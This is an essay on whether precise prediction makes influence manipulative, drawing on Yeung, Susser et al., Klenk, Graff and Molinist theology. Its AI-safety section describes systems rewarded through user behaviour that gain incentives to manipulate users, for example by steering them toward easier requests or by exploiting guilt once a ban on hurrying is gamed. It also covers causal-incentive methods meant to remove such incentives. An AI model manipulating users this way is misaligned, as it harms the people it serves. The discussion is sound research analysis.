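Yeung coined "hypernudge" for nudging that continually adapts to a person. Software collects data about what someone does and where she is. It searches her data and many other people's for correlations that nobody could spot unaided, and infers her habits and interests. It then ranks or highlights her options to steer her towards what the designer prefers. The system records her response and uses it to adjust what she sees next. The data also go back to the designer, who can store them and use them for other purposes.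 The system adjusts further as it detects trends in the whole population.

Facebook's news feed is one of Yeung's examples. According to the figures she cites, the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined what people saw. The feed showed more photographs to users who clicked on them more often.

Yeung contrasts a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver, with Google Maps, which gives each driver different directions and reroutes her if she ignores them. Yeung considers this power "soft" but extraordinarily strong, particularly because one company can apply it to millions of people at once.

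This suggests an argument that precise prediction of individuals turns influence into control. How hard an influence is to resist depends on a person's weaknesses, and a system that tries many approaches on someone and keeps the ones that work will tend to find those weaknesses. Each person could then face the approach they find hardest to resist, even if no single approach would move most people. All the options would remain, but the influence would no longer be easy to avoid, so it would not be a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition.

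Stuart Mills defines hypernudges as systems of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback, and he attributes part of their strength to the way they follow people. A driver who ignores a speed hump has left it behind, but someone who ignores a hypernudge will be nudged again. Often the only way to escape is to leave the service, which is a real loss for someone whose friends use it.

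The effects of persistence and prediction are easy to confuse. Imagine customers who each have a 5% chance of giving in to any one prompt, regardless of how they responded to the others. After twenty prompts, about 64% will have given in at least once. If using a model to predict their responses doubles that chance to 10%, the figure rises to about 88%. The model makes a difference, but in this invented case most of the effect comes from asking twenty times, which doesn't require a model.

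An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the target could not have refused. Most drivers predictably take the turn Google Maps recommends, but a driver who would rather see the coast can go the other way. Google Maps has every feature of a hypernudge, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulative while it is guiding her where she asked to go. She would have good reason to complain if it secretly sent her past a restaurant that had paid for the detour, even if the app had no information about her except her destination.

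### Manipulation as hidden influence

That complaint is central to the account of manipulation that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) and in their longer article, *Online Manipulation*. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning an intentional influence that the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. They object that people who don't know about an influence can't weigh it along with everything else, and so act on someone else's plan while believing that the decision is wholly theirs.

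In their longer article, Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation, and describe vulnerabilities and targeting as the means of hidden influence. They call targeting an "exacerbating condition" because an influence that fits someone's particular vulnerabilities is likely to be more effective. The shorter paper's fuller definition makes targeting look essential, because it adds that manipulators work by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities. Susser and colleagues count hiddenness, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and targeting as marks of a manipulative practice, which they define as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They judge practices because it is often impossible to find out whether a particular person's decision was affected, and without such an effect they would say only that someone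 had tried to manipulate.

Susser and colleagues pair their case of the friends who secretly plant articles about calories with one in which you love martinis but really shouldn't drink. Your friends, who don't want to feel like lushes themselves, parade the finest martinis in front of you. You see what they are doing and you drink. Susser and colleagues deny that these friends manipulated you, even though they led you into a worse decision, but hold that the friends with the articles manipulated you into a better one. Both groups know you well and correctly predict what will move you. Whether the influence was hidden can therefore explain why the verdicts differ, while the quality of the decision and the accuracy of the prediction cannot.

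The verdict on the open temptation assumes too quickly that if you couldn't resist the martinis, your friends coerced you, and if you could, you were simply moved by bad reasons. Your friends haven't removed the option of staying sober or penalized it. If coercion means leaving someone no acceptable alternative, a temptation can overwhelm you without being coercive.

Open guilt trips are even harder for the account to explain. A mother tells her son that after everything she has given up for him, she supposes she can spend Christmas alone. He knows what she is doing, and he comes. Susser and colleagues apply the same dilemma and conclude that this is not manipulation. In the shorter paper they suggest that such people are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of some, but this mother hid nothing and still got her way. The encyclopedia entry considers whether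 it might be enough for the manipulator's intention to be hidden, but her intention is plain too. Most people would call what she did manipulative, and it seems better to conclude that hidden influence is one form of manipulation than that they are all mistaken. She also knows which sacrifice to mention, so an influence can be both open and closely targeted.

A subtler difficulty arises when a target knows that a message is personalised but not how, as Dana would if the adviser's message were labelled "Chosen for you". Sunstein doubted that anyone could say how much must be disclosed, and asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only a roughly correct idea of why the warning is there and how it works. If the public learned that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings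 to drive smokers to drink, they would rightly feel manipulated.

By that standard, the label is enough only in some cases. Dana will probably assume that the company chose the message because of her interests or her progress in the course. If the message is B, which explains how to switch off the drills, she is roughly right, and it doesn't matter that she could not describe the software. If it is C, and the system chose it because she agrees to things when she is tired, she is badly wrong, and the label may make matters worse by giving her more confidence in the message. She needs to know the basis on which the system chose the message, and she can't learn that from the word "personalised".

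### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

Susser and colleagues apply their account to practices that had caused public alarm. They find the clearest case in the leaked Facebook strategy of showing teenagers advertisements at moments when they felt like failures. The teenagers would be unlikely to know why an advertisement had appeared just then. Susser and colleagues write that using the strategy would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", but Facebook denied having used it.

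Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data through a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, but the app could reach their friends' accounts too, so the firm may have acquired data on as many as 87 million people. The firm said it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and match messages to it. One of its founders later said it had set out to target people's "inner demons". Susser and colleagues judge the practice manipulative, though they admit that nobody knows how well it worked. They base this judgment on what the firm was trying to do and on voters' ignorance of it. The judgment would hold even if the personality profiles were poor, provided the strategy could be expected to sway some people. This counts against the claim that manipulation requires accurate prediction.

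Uber showed its drivers maps that mixed current demand for rides with predicted demand, which enticed them towards uncertain rewards. Susser and colleagues call this clearly manipulative. The maps predicted passenger demand, and they would mislead even drivers about whom Uber knew nothing. Susser and colleagues are more lenient about Uber's practice of lining up the next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is happening.

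They also conclude that messages like "you're $10 away from making $330", which appeared when drivers tried to log off, are not manipulative. These messages exploit people's preoccupation with reaching goals, but they are neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They suggest the messages would be manipulative if the app secretly timed them for when a driver was desperate, for example by tying the goals to bills coming due.

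That variation changes two things at once. The misleading map was already manipulative without any targeting, so to consider targeting separately, suppose the app openly tells the driver, "Your rent is due on Friday, and two more hours would cover it." This message is very closely targeted, and he may well resent the company for knowing about his rent. But if the message is true, it gives him a relevant reason to keep driving, and he can see why he is getting it, so it need not be manipulative.

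Targeting may still make manipulation worse where it already exists, though researchers would need experiments to measure how much it adds to the effect. Targeting also isolates people, whether or not it makes a message more persuasive. Anyone who sees a misleading billboard can criticise it and warn others, but if only one person receives a message, nobody else may ever find out about it. A company can also use the same knowledge to protect people. A bookmaker could stop sending offers to customers who are losing control, and it would need accurate predictions to do this well.

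### Knowing what the target does not

Some critics object more to the influencer's knowledge advantage over the target than to the message. In a 2014 article on "digital market manipulation", the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that firms could now discover and exploit the limits of each consumer's ability to look after their own interests. He wrote that firms would be able to "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born". In one technique he described, firms nudge people into revealing more than they intended, then use that information to improve the next nudge.

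Keeping a fact secret is a poor defence if a firm can infer it from what similar people have revealed. Susser and colleagues describe research by Michal Kosinski and others showing that Facebook "likes" alone could indicate a user's sexual orientation, religion and political views. They add that patterns across a population may reveal weaknesses that individuals cannot see in themselves. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, emphasises that the data come from other people too. He argues that the more privileged users of digital media unintentionally generate data that feed systems used to control, manipulate and discriminate against people all over the world. He proposes "predictive privacy" as a value that existing ethical and legal traditions do not yet fully recognise.

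This matters for manipulation because people protect themselves partly by knowing their own weak points. Someone who knows she spends too much when she is sad can leave her card at home. But she can't guard against a pattern she has never noticed, and she can't allow for an influencer knowing about it unless she is aware that the influencer does.

But unequal knowledge is not in itself manipulation. A doctor may infer from a blood test something the patient neither disclosed nor suspected, and then tell him. Suppose the language company finds that Dana abandons most hobbies about six weeks after she starts them, which she has never realised. The company could tell her and let her decide whether to continue, or it could keep the pattern to itself and offer her a non-refundable annual plan in the fifth week, while she is still enthusiastic. The inference is equally accurate in both cases, but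 only the second gives her reason to feel manipulated.

Calo wrote that a firm's ability to influence people should raise a red flag when combined with "divergent interests", but he did not think the ability alone was enough to cause concern. Susser and colleagues think this misses the deeper harm, since the friends with the articles wanted what was best for you and still took part of the decision away from you. They have a point, but conflicting interests help explain why firms hide what they know. The language company, for example, would lose money by telling Dana about her six-week habit.

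### Nudges that fit the target's own goals

The case for personalised nudges starts from what Sunstein calls the problem of heterogeneity, which is that a uniform nudge may help most people but harm the rest. Stuart Mills cites a study by Beshears and colleagues of a message meant to encourage saving. A minority misread it as permission to spend more now. A nudger who could identify that minority could leave them alone or send them something else.

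Suppose, as a made-up example, that an employer's default option benefits 70 employees by 10 points each but leaves another 30 worse off by 15 points each, because they rarely change defaults even when these don't suit them. Applying the default to everyone yields a total gain of 250 points, while applying it only to those it benefits yields 700. If the employer's predictions are wrong for one person in five in each group, the gain is still 470, and personalising does better than the uniform default as long as they are wrong for fewer than about 39% of each group. More accurate prediction makes the employees as a whole better off here, so better prediction does not always make influence worse.

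Personalising a nudge need not take much data. Mills describes a study by Page, Castleman and Meyer in which high-school students received text messages about applying for US federal aid for higher education. The messages depended on how far each student had got with the application. Students who had not begun were told to begin, and those who had finished were told to check whether they needed to supply anything else. A short computer script was enough to choose the messages. Mills calls this "crude" personalisation, a term borrowed from Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz. Tailoring the messages this way does not seem manipulative, and with a uniform reminder many students would have been told to do what they had already done.

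But all this assumes that the nudger is trying to benefit the people being nudged. Saghai points out that the concept of a nudge doesn't guarantee this, since shops nudge customers for the shops' own profit. A subscription company could use personalised defaults to renew automatically for customers who never check their bank statements and to ask everyone else first. Its predictions might be excellent, and each customer would get the default that was best for the company.

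An app can also serve both aims on one screen. Susser gives the example of the fitness app Garmin Connect. When a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline beside a list of ten healthy work habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. A user who has bought a fitness tracker presumably wants to know when she is walking less, and may be glad of some advice. The app used the same data to help her openly and to time an advertisement disguised as advice.

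## Choosing a message because it will work

Garmin's app used the same record of a user's steps for its graph and its advertisement, so that record can't explain why only the advertisement seems manipulative. One explanation is that the advertisement was disguised. Another is that Garmin showed her the graph to inform her but chose the advertisement because it was likely to sell. Some philosophers base their accounts of manipulation on the second explanation. They place the fault in the influencer's reasons for choosing a message, regardless of what the message says or how accurate the prediction behind it was.

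### A politician with good arguments

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes Candidate Green, who runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on that, so she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters. She then adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, whether or not she agrees with it, and argues for these positions persuasively. She wins, and begins to carry out environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin judges that she acted manipulatively, even though he stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so people who vote for her platform do so for good reasons.

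Claudia Mills's definition of manipulation as disguising bad reasons as good ones can't explain this verdict. Gorin points out that a good reason can work as well as a bad one, so people who care only about what works will give good reasons whenever those work better. In another of his cases, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and first gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust him. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie, but Gorin thinks he was still manipulating you.

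Green's case is weaker evidence than it seems, because she also conceals what she will do in office, and that alone might explain why she is judged manipulative. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a simpler case. A politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins, though she doesn't care about the environment at all. Klenk calls this manipulation too.

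The intuition is weaker for a defence barrister, who would argue just as hard for the other side if it had hired her. Few jurors would say that she manipulates them with a sound argument. They know her role, so they don't take her conviction as evidence. But voters do take a politician's apparent conviction as evidence, for instance of what she will do when the polls change. So part of what seems wrong with Klenk's politician may be what she lets people believe about herself.

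### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, by means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. He calls this the indifference view. Elsewhere he compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit. Unlike liars, who want you to believe something false, bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk dropped his earlier term, "careless" influence, because it suggested that manipulators are lazy. Klenk (2022) notes in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that Iago schemes with great care. But Iago doesn't care whether Othello sees any real reasons, as long as the hints make him act.

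In Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), a typical manipulator chooses a method, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and would have used it even if it had shown that person no reason to do it. This suggests a test for the reminders to be mindful that the meditation app Headspace sends its users. The reminders are manipulative if the app's designers would have sent them simply to keep people using the app, even if they gave users no reason to stop and meditate, but not if the designers would have dropped any reminder that gave no such reason.

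The test concerns the means of influence, whatever the goal. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level may sincerely believe that her customers have good reason to eat it. But she doesn't choose that spot to show them the reason, so on Klenk's view she manipulates them, even though she does it for their own good.

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, which makes them hard to apply to software. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers whether the intention could belong to the company, its staff or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its staff. Each member of staff may truthfully deny having intended, or even foreseen, the effect on users. Few people would want to base a complaint on the claim that an algorithm has intentions of its own.

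Klenk avoids the problem by asking what function a design serves. Designers use the term "roach motel" for websites that make it tiresome to cancel a subscription. The function of such a design is to lock customers in, and this explains the design even if no employee set out to trap anyone. YouTube's "watch next" feature likewise selects videos for their expected effect on viewers, so it can offer an extremist video that will achieve that effect whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch it.

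In an example from Graff, Alice scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings and then sees an advertisement for concert tickets. The site's algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click at such moments. In a variation, a friend who knows nothing of her mood happens to write just then and suggest the same concert. Alice may decide equally badly in both cases, but only the advertisement appeared because of the effect it would have on her. Graff quotes a condition from Pepp and colleagues that captures this difference: an influence is manipulation only if it occurred partly because it tends to have that effect.

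Graff doubts that such conditions help much in practice, since often nobody can explain why a complex neural network produced a particular output. He proposes instead that online influence, whether or not it is manipulative, is pro tanto wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. That may well be a better basis for regulation. But his objection is weaker against the indifference view, because we can know what a company trained its system to maximise without knowing why the system picked one video over another. Graff himself reports that social media companies train their models to increase time on the site, interactions and clicks on advertisements.

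If Klenk is right, accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A man who sulks to get his way manipulates even if he has no idea whether it will work, because he is indifferent to reasons. An adviser who foresees exactly how a client will respond does not manipulate if the adviser is only willing to say things that show the client a reason. Prediction matters because anyone who chooses messages by their effect has to estimate that effect.

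### Dana's two advisers

Suppose Dana is thinking of cancelling her language course, and has a 40% chance of staying if she gets message A (she can pause the course), 60% if she gets message B (she can switch off the drills she hates) and 85% if she gets message C (the false deadline). One adviser sends the message predicted to work best. Another first discards any message that gives Dana no genuine reason to stay, then sends the one predicted to work best among the rest.

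The first adviser sends C and the second sends B. They know the same things about Dana, and if their response model is accurate, both know that C would work best. The second adviser accepts a chance of success 25 percentage points lower in order to be honest.

A less reliable model might rank the messages correctly only some of the time. The rest of the time, each adviser would in effect pick at random, the first from all three messages and the second from A and B.

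| How often the model ranks correctly | First adviser sends C | First adviser keeps Dana | Second adviser keeps Dana | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (random choice) | 33% | 61.7% | 50% | 11.7 |
| Half the time | 67% | 73.3% | 55% | 18.3 |
| Always | 100% | 85% | 60% | 25 |

Accuracy helps both advisers, but it helps the first one more and makes their conduct differ more. The first adviser sends Dana the false deadline a third of the time, by chance, with no working model, and every time with a perfect one. This supports a limited version of the aggravating claim: where deception works best, better prediction makes an unscrupulous influencer deceive more often.

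The result reverses if deception doesn't work best. If C would keep Dana only 50% of the time, a more accurate model would lead the first adviser away from C, and at full accuracy both advisers would send B. On Klenk's view, the first adviser would still be manipulating Dana, because they would have sent C if it had worked better. Klenk makes the same point about a political trickster who discovers that voters are rational and well informed: the trickster would switch to good arguments, but there would still be something manipulative about him.

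Dana has less reason to rely on the first adviser, even though both give her the same honest answer. This will seem odd to anyone who judges influence by the message alone. But on a night when she is more tired and the false deadline would work better, the first adviser will send it.

Klenk's distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated may reduce the oddity. He holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that we can't tell this from the influencer's state of mind alone. The first adviser acts manipulatively in sending B, but whether Dana is manipulated into staying depends on whether she was entitled to an adviser who cared about showing her reasons. That entitlement is much less clear when the advice is good.

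### Mixed motives, half-truths and ordinary selling

Klenk can deny that the second adviser is indifferent, although this adviser also checks what will work and a critic might call that a kind of indifference. His condition is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons, and the second adviser would have discarded B in that case. Revealing reasons need not be the adviser's only motive, so using a forecast to choose between two honest messages is not manipulative.

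Real motives are often mixed. A third adviser might prefer honest messages but send C if it is more than 20 percentage points more effective. With C at 85% and B at 60%, the adviser sends Dana C, with its false deadline. If C's rate were 75%, the adviser would send her B. In that case, the adviser would not have sent B if it had been just as effective but empty, yet would have switched to C if C had been slightly more effective. Klenk's test doesn't clearly settle whether B is then manipulative until we decide which hypothetical changes count.

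It is also unclear what counts as revealing a reason. Klenk counts anything that makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. This can include a picture or a display of emotion as well as an argument. But a message can reveal one reason and hide another. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* considers a persuader who gives sound arguments but suppresses evidence the listener would find relevant. Suppose Dana's adviser sends B knowing that the company will close the course in the spring. Everything in B is true, and it answers her real objection.

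Klenk's formal definition requires only that the means reveal reasons for doing what the influencer wants, so B seems to pass. Better prediction makes this gap in the definition more serious. An adviser with forty true facts to choose from could use a response model to find the one that will influence Dana most, and leave out the three that would have changed her mind. Restricting influencers to true and relevant statements therefore isn't enough. They would also have to choose facts based on what Dana would want to know before deciding, including those that count against what they want her to do.

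The most common objection to the indifference view is that it counts nearly everyone as a manipulator. Klenk concedes that a great many economic transactions would count as manipulative, because sellers rarely choose their methods to show buyers reasons. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents manipulate small children all the time, often permissibly. He also allows that coercion may be manipulation with force added.

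This view is consistent, but it makes even dressing smartly for a job interview manipulative. If interview suits, shop window displays and robbers' threats all count as manipulative, then knowing that a message was manipulative does very little to help Dana decide whether she has a complaint. She would still need to know whether it deceived her, exploited her tiredness or worked against her interests, the features that rival definitions pick out. Klenk accepts part of this worry, listing as a key challenge how to recognise manipulation by generative AI without classifying too many such systems as manipulative.

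The indifference view seems better at describing a fault in influencers than at defining manipulation. It explains why we distrust Dana's first adviser even when the adviser tells her the truth.

### Optimising the user

Writers on AI safety reached a similar idea by thinking about objectives. In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *User maximization* for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The entry concerns AI systems that choose whatever action maximises some quantity. Yudkowsky writes that if this quantity depends partly on what the user does, the designers have "just told the AI to optimize the user".

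The entry's example is a system that maximises the probability of carrying out its user's instructions. The system can raise that probability by getting better at the tasks or by getting the user to ask for easier ones. The second way is possible because the instructions are a variable in the formula, though the designers probably thought of them as fixed. The system could therefore manipulate the user without anyone intending it. Similarly, a company that tells its software to maximise the chance that Dana renews has made her decision something the software can try to influence.

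Yudkowsky's point is about incentives and doesn't depend on how accurately the system predicts the user. A system with a poor model of the user would be bad at getting the user to give it easier instructions, but it would have the same incentive to do so.

### Separating what an agent knows from what it gains by changing

Computer scientists have made this distinction precise with diagrams. A diagram of Dana's case has four boxes: her reason for quitting, the adviser's message, her state of mind after reading it, and whether she renews, which also determines the adviser's reward. An arrow from one box to another means that the first affects the second. One arrow runs from Dana's reason to the message, because the adviser knows the reason and can act on it. Her reason and the message each have an arrow to her state of mind, which has an arrow to renewal.

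*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses such drawings, called causal influence diagrams, to define two kinds of incentive. The adviser has a response incentive on Dana's reason for quitting, because the best message depends on it. If her reason were the price, a discount might work best. The adviser has an instrumental control incentive on her state of mind, because changing it is a way of getting the reward. In the diagram, this incentive corresponds to a chain of arrows from the message through her state of mind to the reward.

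The second definition requires that the agent be able to bring about the change. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had criticised an earlier analysis for including events that the agent could not feasibly achieve. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) sums up the result as the question of what the agent is both interested in controlling and able to control.

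Suppose that only the source of the reward changes, so that a reviewer compares the message with Dana's reason for quitting and rewards the adviser if the message answers it truthfully. The diagram now has arrows to the reward from the message and from her reason, but not from her state of mind. The adviser still needs to know why she wants to leave and may foresee her reaction perfectly, but no longer gains anything by causing one reaction rather than another. An agent can therefore know how someone will react without having any incentive to change them.

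It matters who the reviewer is. If Dana rates the message herself, her state of mind again affects the reward, as it does when developers train AI systems on users' approval.

A company that depends on renewals may not want to stop rewarding an agent for them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to keep the reward but remove part of the incentive it creates. They call a part of the world "delicate" if the agent should have no incentive to control it, such as users' preferences. Their method trains the agent to maximise only those effects on the reward that do not pass through the delicate part. Rewarding the agent for encouraging the right preferences instead would require someone to specify what those preferences are.

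Suppose Dana has a 30% chance of renewing if she receives no message, and C raises this to 85% purely by making her feel hurried. Her sense of hurry is the delicate part, so the adviser scores C by estimating how likely she would be to renew if she received it but felt no more hurried than she would have without it. That gives C a score of 30%. B works for a different reason, which is that she can now take the course without the drills, so it keeps its score of 60%. The adviser sends B, without anyone having to list the honest messages.

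An agent trained this way may still affect the delicate part by accident. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to control something from trying not to influence it and from trying to keep it constant. If B happened to make Dana anxious, the adviser would have no reason to prefer or prevent that outcome. Under the condition that Graff quotes from Pepp and colleagues, such an accidental effect is not manipulation, though Dana would still be anxious.

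The designers must also decide which beliefs to treat as delicate, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. B, too, works by changing Dana's mind, since she has to learn that she can switch off the drills. If the designers treat all her beliefs as delicate, B's score falls to 30% and the adviser gains nothing by telling her anything. If they protect only her sense of hurry, the adviser can still flatter her. To choose the right beliefs to protect, they need to know which ways of changing a person's mind are legitimate, and philosophers disagree about that when they define manipulation.

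An instrumental control incentive also does not show that anyone is manipulating. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results has such an incentive to influence her pupils' understanding, and the best way to do so may be to teach well. The incentive is still a reason to look closely at her methods.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from 2025 or later on how to give AI systems safe motives, treats a robust definition of manipulation as something still to be found. Such a definition would have to withstand specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, an adviser whose designers had ruled out making Dana feel hurried might make her feel guilty instead.

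## If the prediction were perfect: arguments from limiting cases

Honest teachers and doctors predict how people will respond without manipulating them, but their predictions are sometimes wrong. To test whether perfect prediction would be different, we need cases where the person or institution doing the influencing always predicts correctly. Theologians have argued for more than four centuries about a God who knows how each person would respond to anything. Economists have built models of a prosecutor who knows exactly how much evidence will persuade a judge, and of an online platform that knows which products will look better to its users than they are.

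### A God who knows what everyone would do

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, wanted to explain how God could govern the world in detail if people have libertarian freedom, meaning that nothing determines their free choices in advance and they could choose otherwise. He proposed that God has middle knowledge, knowledge of what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation.

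The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* gives the example of John, who might ask Stefana to marry him. Even if John never asks, God knows whether she would accept. This knowledge is "middle" because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and his knowledge of what he has decided to bring about. It is not a necessary truth that Stefana would accept. But God doesn't make it true either, because then the choice would not be hers.

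Middle knowledge is in effect a response model that covers everyone and is never wrong. If God wants Stefana to marry John and knows that she would accept if John asked, God only has to arrange for him to ask. Adams (1991) remarks in *An Anti-Molinist Argument* that anyone who knew how people would respond to every combination of incentives could probably become "emperor of the world" without being omnipotent.

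But even a perfect response model does not guarantee control. If Stefana would refuse John in every possible situation, God can know this but can't use the knowledge to make her freely accept. Molina's followers disagree about how often God meets such limits. Adams reports that Francisco Suárez thought it "incredible" that God could not obtain almost any free act through such knowledge, while Alvin Plantinga argued that the most desirable patterns of free action might be out of reach. An adviser with a perfect model of Dana could likewise learn from it that no message would keep her on her language course.

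### Does such a God manipulate people?

William Hasker argued in 1990 that a God who took no risks would be the greatest manipulator conceivable. He compared such a God to a parent who refuses to take risks in bringing up her children, and so never lets them lead their own lives. In a later example, a child proudly shows her mother a picture, and her mother answers that she set things up so that the child would draw exactly that. The mother seems to have taken something away from the child, even though nobody guided the child's hand.

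In a similar story by Nick Trakakis (2006), a father is choosing between two schools for his son. He knows infallibly that his son would become a criminal if he went to one and a responsible adult if he went to the other. Trakakis doesn't blame the father for choosing the better school, but he thinks that the son's development has a "contrived quality" because his father guaranteed it in advance. In a footnote, Trakakis adds that God would rob people of free will by using his knowledge of what they would do, not merely by having it. This is close to the purest form of the sufficiency claim, on which a perfect predictor would be harmless until it acted on its predictions, and would then be manipulating people even if it acted for their own good.

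But every parent who chooses a school carefully acts on a prediction. Suppose a father is 80% sure that a school will suit his son, then reads the inspectors' reports and becomes 99% sure. It would be strange if finding better evidence about schools had brought him closer to manipulating his son. Trakakis could say that influence becomes manipulative only at complete certainty, because a father who merely hopes for a good result leaves other outcomes open. But then his argument would not apply to any human influencer, however good their data.

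According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Molina's defenders reply more generally that critics who raise objections about risk assume what they are trying to prove, namely that people cannot be free if God knows in advance what they will do.

Dean Zimmerman made the objection more vivid in 2009 by arguing that Molina's followers must accept two strange possibilities. The first is that God could control people through details that seem unrelated to them. For instance, Stefana might freely accept John if certain specks of dust had formed one pattern before the Big Bang, and freely refuse him if they had formed another. The second is a world in which God can get every possible person to take any action open to them. Zimmerman called these "voodoo worlds" and thought that people in them would be too easy to control to be free.

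Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, answers the point about dust with the rule that a circumstance is irrelevant to what someone would freely do if it doesn't affect her mental states. God would then have to influence Stefana through what she sees, hears, remembers or feels, as other people do. Bergmann recognises that this makes God's control less bizarre but no less complete.

### Complete control and freedom

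Zimmerman was tempted to say that being free means, by definition, not being under someone else's complete control. He admitted, "I do not see how to prove this", and instead told stories to make it plausible. Thomas Flint replied in 2015 that Zimmerman had given no argument that complete control is inconsistent with freedom, and that the stories should not persuade anyone who was undecided. Flint also pointed out that on Molina's view Stefana can still refuse. If she did, it would be false that she would accept, and God would never have believed that she would. A perfectly reliable forecast does not prove that she could not have resisted, just as a driver's predictable turn does not prove that he had to take it.

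Flint may be right that nobody has shown an inconsistency, but that doesn't show that complete control and freedom are consistent. Adams, developing an earlier argument of Hasker's, tries to show that they are not, at least if God controls people in the way Molina described. His argument concerns what explains what, rather than what comes first in time. Applied to Stefana, it goes as follows:

1. God takes into account what Stefana would do when he decides whether to create her. So the truth that she would accept John helps to explain God's decision.
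2. God's decision helps to explain why she exists, and her existence helps to explain her choices.
3. Explanation of this kind carries over from one link to the next. So the truth that she would accept comes before her choice in the order of explanation.
4. If her choice is free in the libertarian sense, nothing that rules out her refusing can come before it in that order.
5. The truth that she would accept if John asked does rule out her refusing when he asks. So her choice is not free.

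Adams considers the fourth step the most debatable and expects Molina's followers to attack it. They could say that a free choice only has to help explain any truth that rules out the alternative, and that Stefana's acceptance helps to explain why it is true that she would accept. Adams finds this hard to believe, because her acceptance would then help to explain something that God relied on when he decided to create her. That seems circular, though someone who already believes in middle knowledge may accept the circularity.

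Even if Adams is right, his argument does not carry over to human influencers. It depends on God having created Stefana in light of what she would do, whereas Dana's adviser had no say in whether Dana would exist. The adviser's forecast also rests on Dana's past behaviour and that of similar people, and it doesn't help explain why she exists to make a choice.

People can also lose their freedom without being manipulated. Bruce Langtry (1996) imagines a prison governor who leaves all the doors unlocked but can tell five minutes ahead when a prisoner will decide to leave, and locks them just in time. The prisoners are not free to go, but the governor hasn't manipulated them. She uses her foresight to take away an option, which is closer to coercion, and she does so without deceiving, tempting or pressing anyone. Iago does manipulate Othello, yet most readers think Othello is free enough to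 be blamed for killing Desdemona. *On Molinism and Manipulation* concludes both that Molina's God would engage in objectionable manipulation and that people under his control would lack libertarian freedom, but these conclusions need separate arguments because neither follows from the other.

### Parents and con artists

Bergmann makes four replies to the objection about complete control. The first is that, for all anyone knows, a world in which God can obtain every possible action is impossible. He admits that this reply is of limited use because, for all anyone knows, such a world is possible.

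His second reply is that controlling everyone threatens freedom no more than controlling one person does. In the Gospel of Luke, Jesus tells his disciples what to say to get a man to let them take his donkey, and seems to know that the man will freely agree. Zimmerman accepts that if this man is free, so are the people in a voodoo world, but he concludes that none of them are free, while Bergmann concludes that they all are.

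The donkey story is also a good test of whether perfect prediction makes a request manipulative. The disciples tell the man, "The Lord has need of it", which is the real reason for the request, and he can weigh it for himself. If Jesus had been unsure of the answer and told them to try asking, they would have said the same thing, so it is hard to see how his certainty could make their words manipulative.

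Bergmann's third reply concerns the word "manipulation", which usually suggests bad motives, harm and a lack of respect. If critics define it as controlling people through knowledge of what they would freely do, they can't assume it is also bad. Bergmann thinks parents are sometimes right to exercise some of this control over their children, including adult ones. Even well-meaning parents can go too far, but he thinks God would not, because God is perfectly good and a creator's relationship to his creatures differs from a parent's relationship to a child.

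The fourth reply addresses open theists such as Zimmerman, who believe that God does not know in advance everything that free people will do. Even their God understands human behaviour, and each person's motives, weaknesses and history, far better than any human could. Bergmann says this God would have a "super-charged version" of the control that parents have over their children and con artists have over their marks. Open theists should agree that a loving God would use such control for people's good. He argues that they then have no reason to think God's goodness would rule out using the more complete control that middle knowledge would give.

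A parent and a con artist may know the same young man equally well but use that knowledge differently, as Othello's friend and Iago do. This again counts against the claim that accurate prediction is sufficient to make influence manipulative. Michael Murray and Michael Rea (2008) observe that if you knew for certain how your friends would respond to anything you did, you could easily manipulate them like puppets, though they would still be responding freely. You could also use that knowledge to benefit them, for example by choosing birthday presents they would love.

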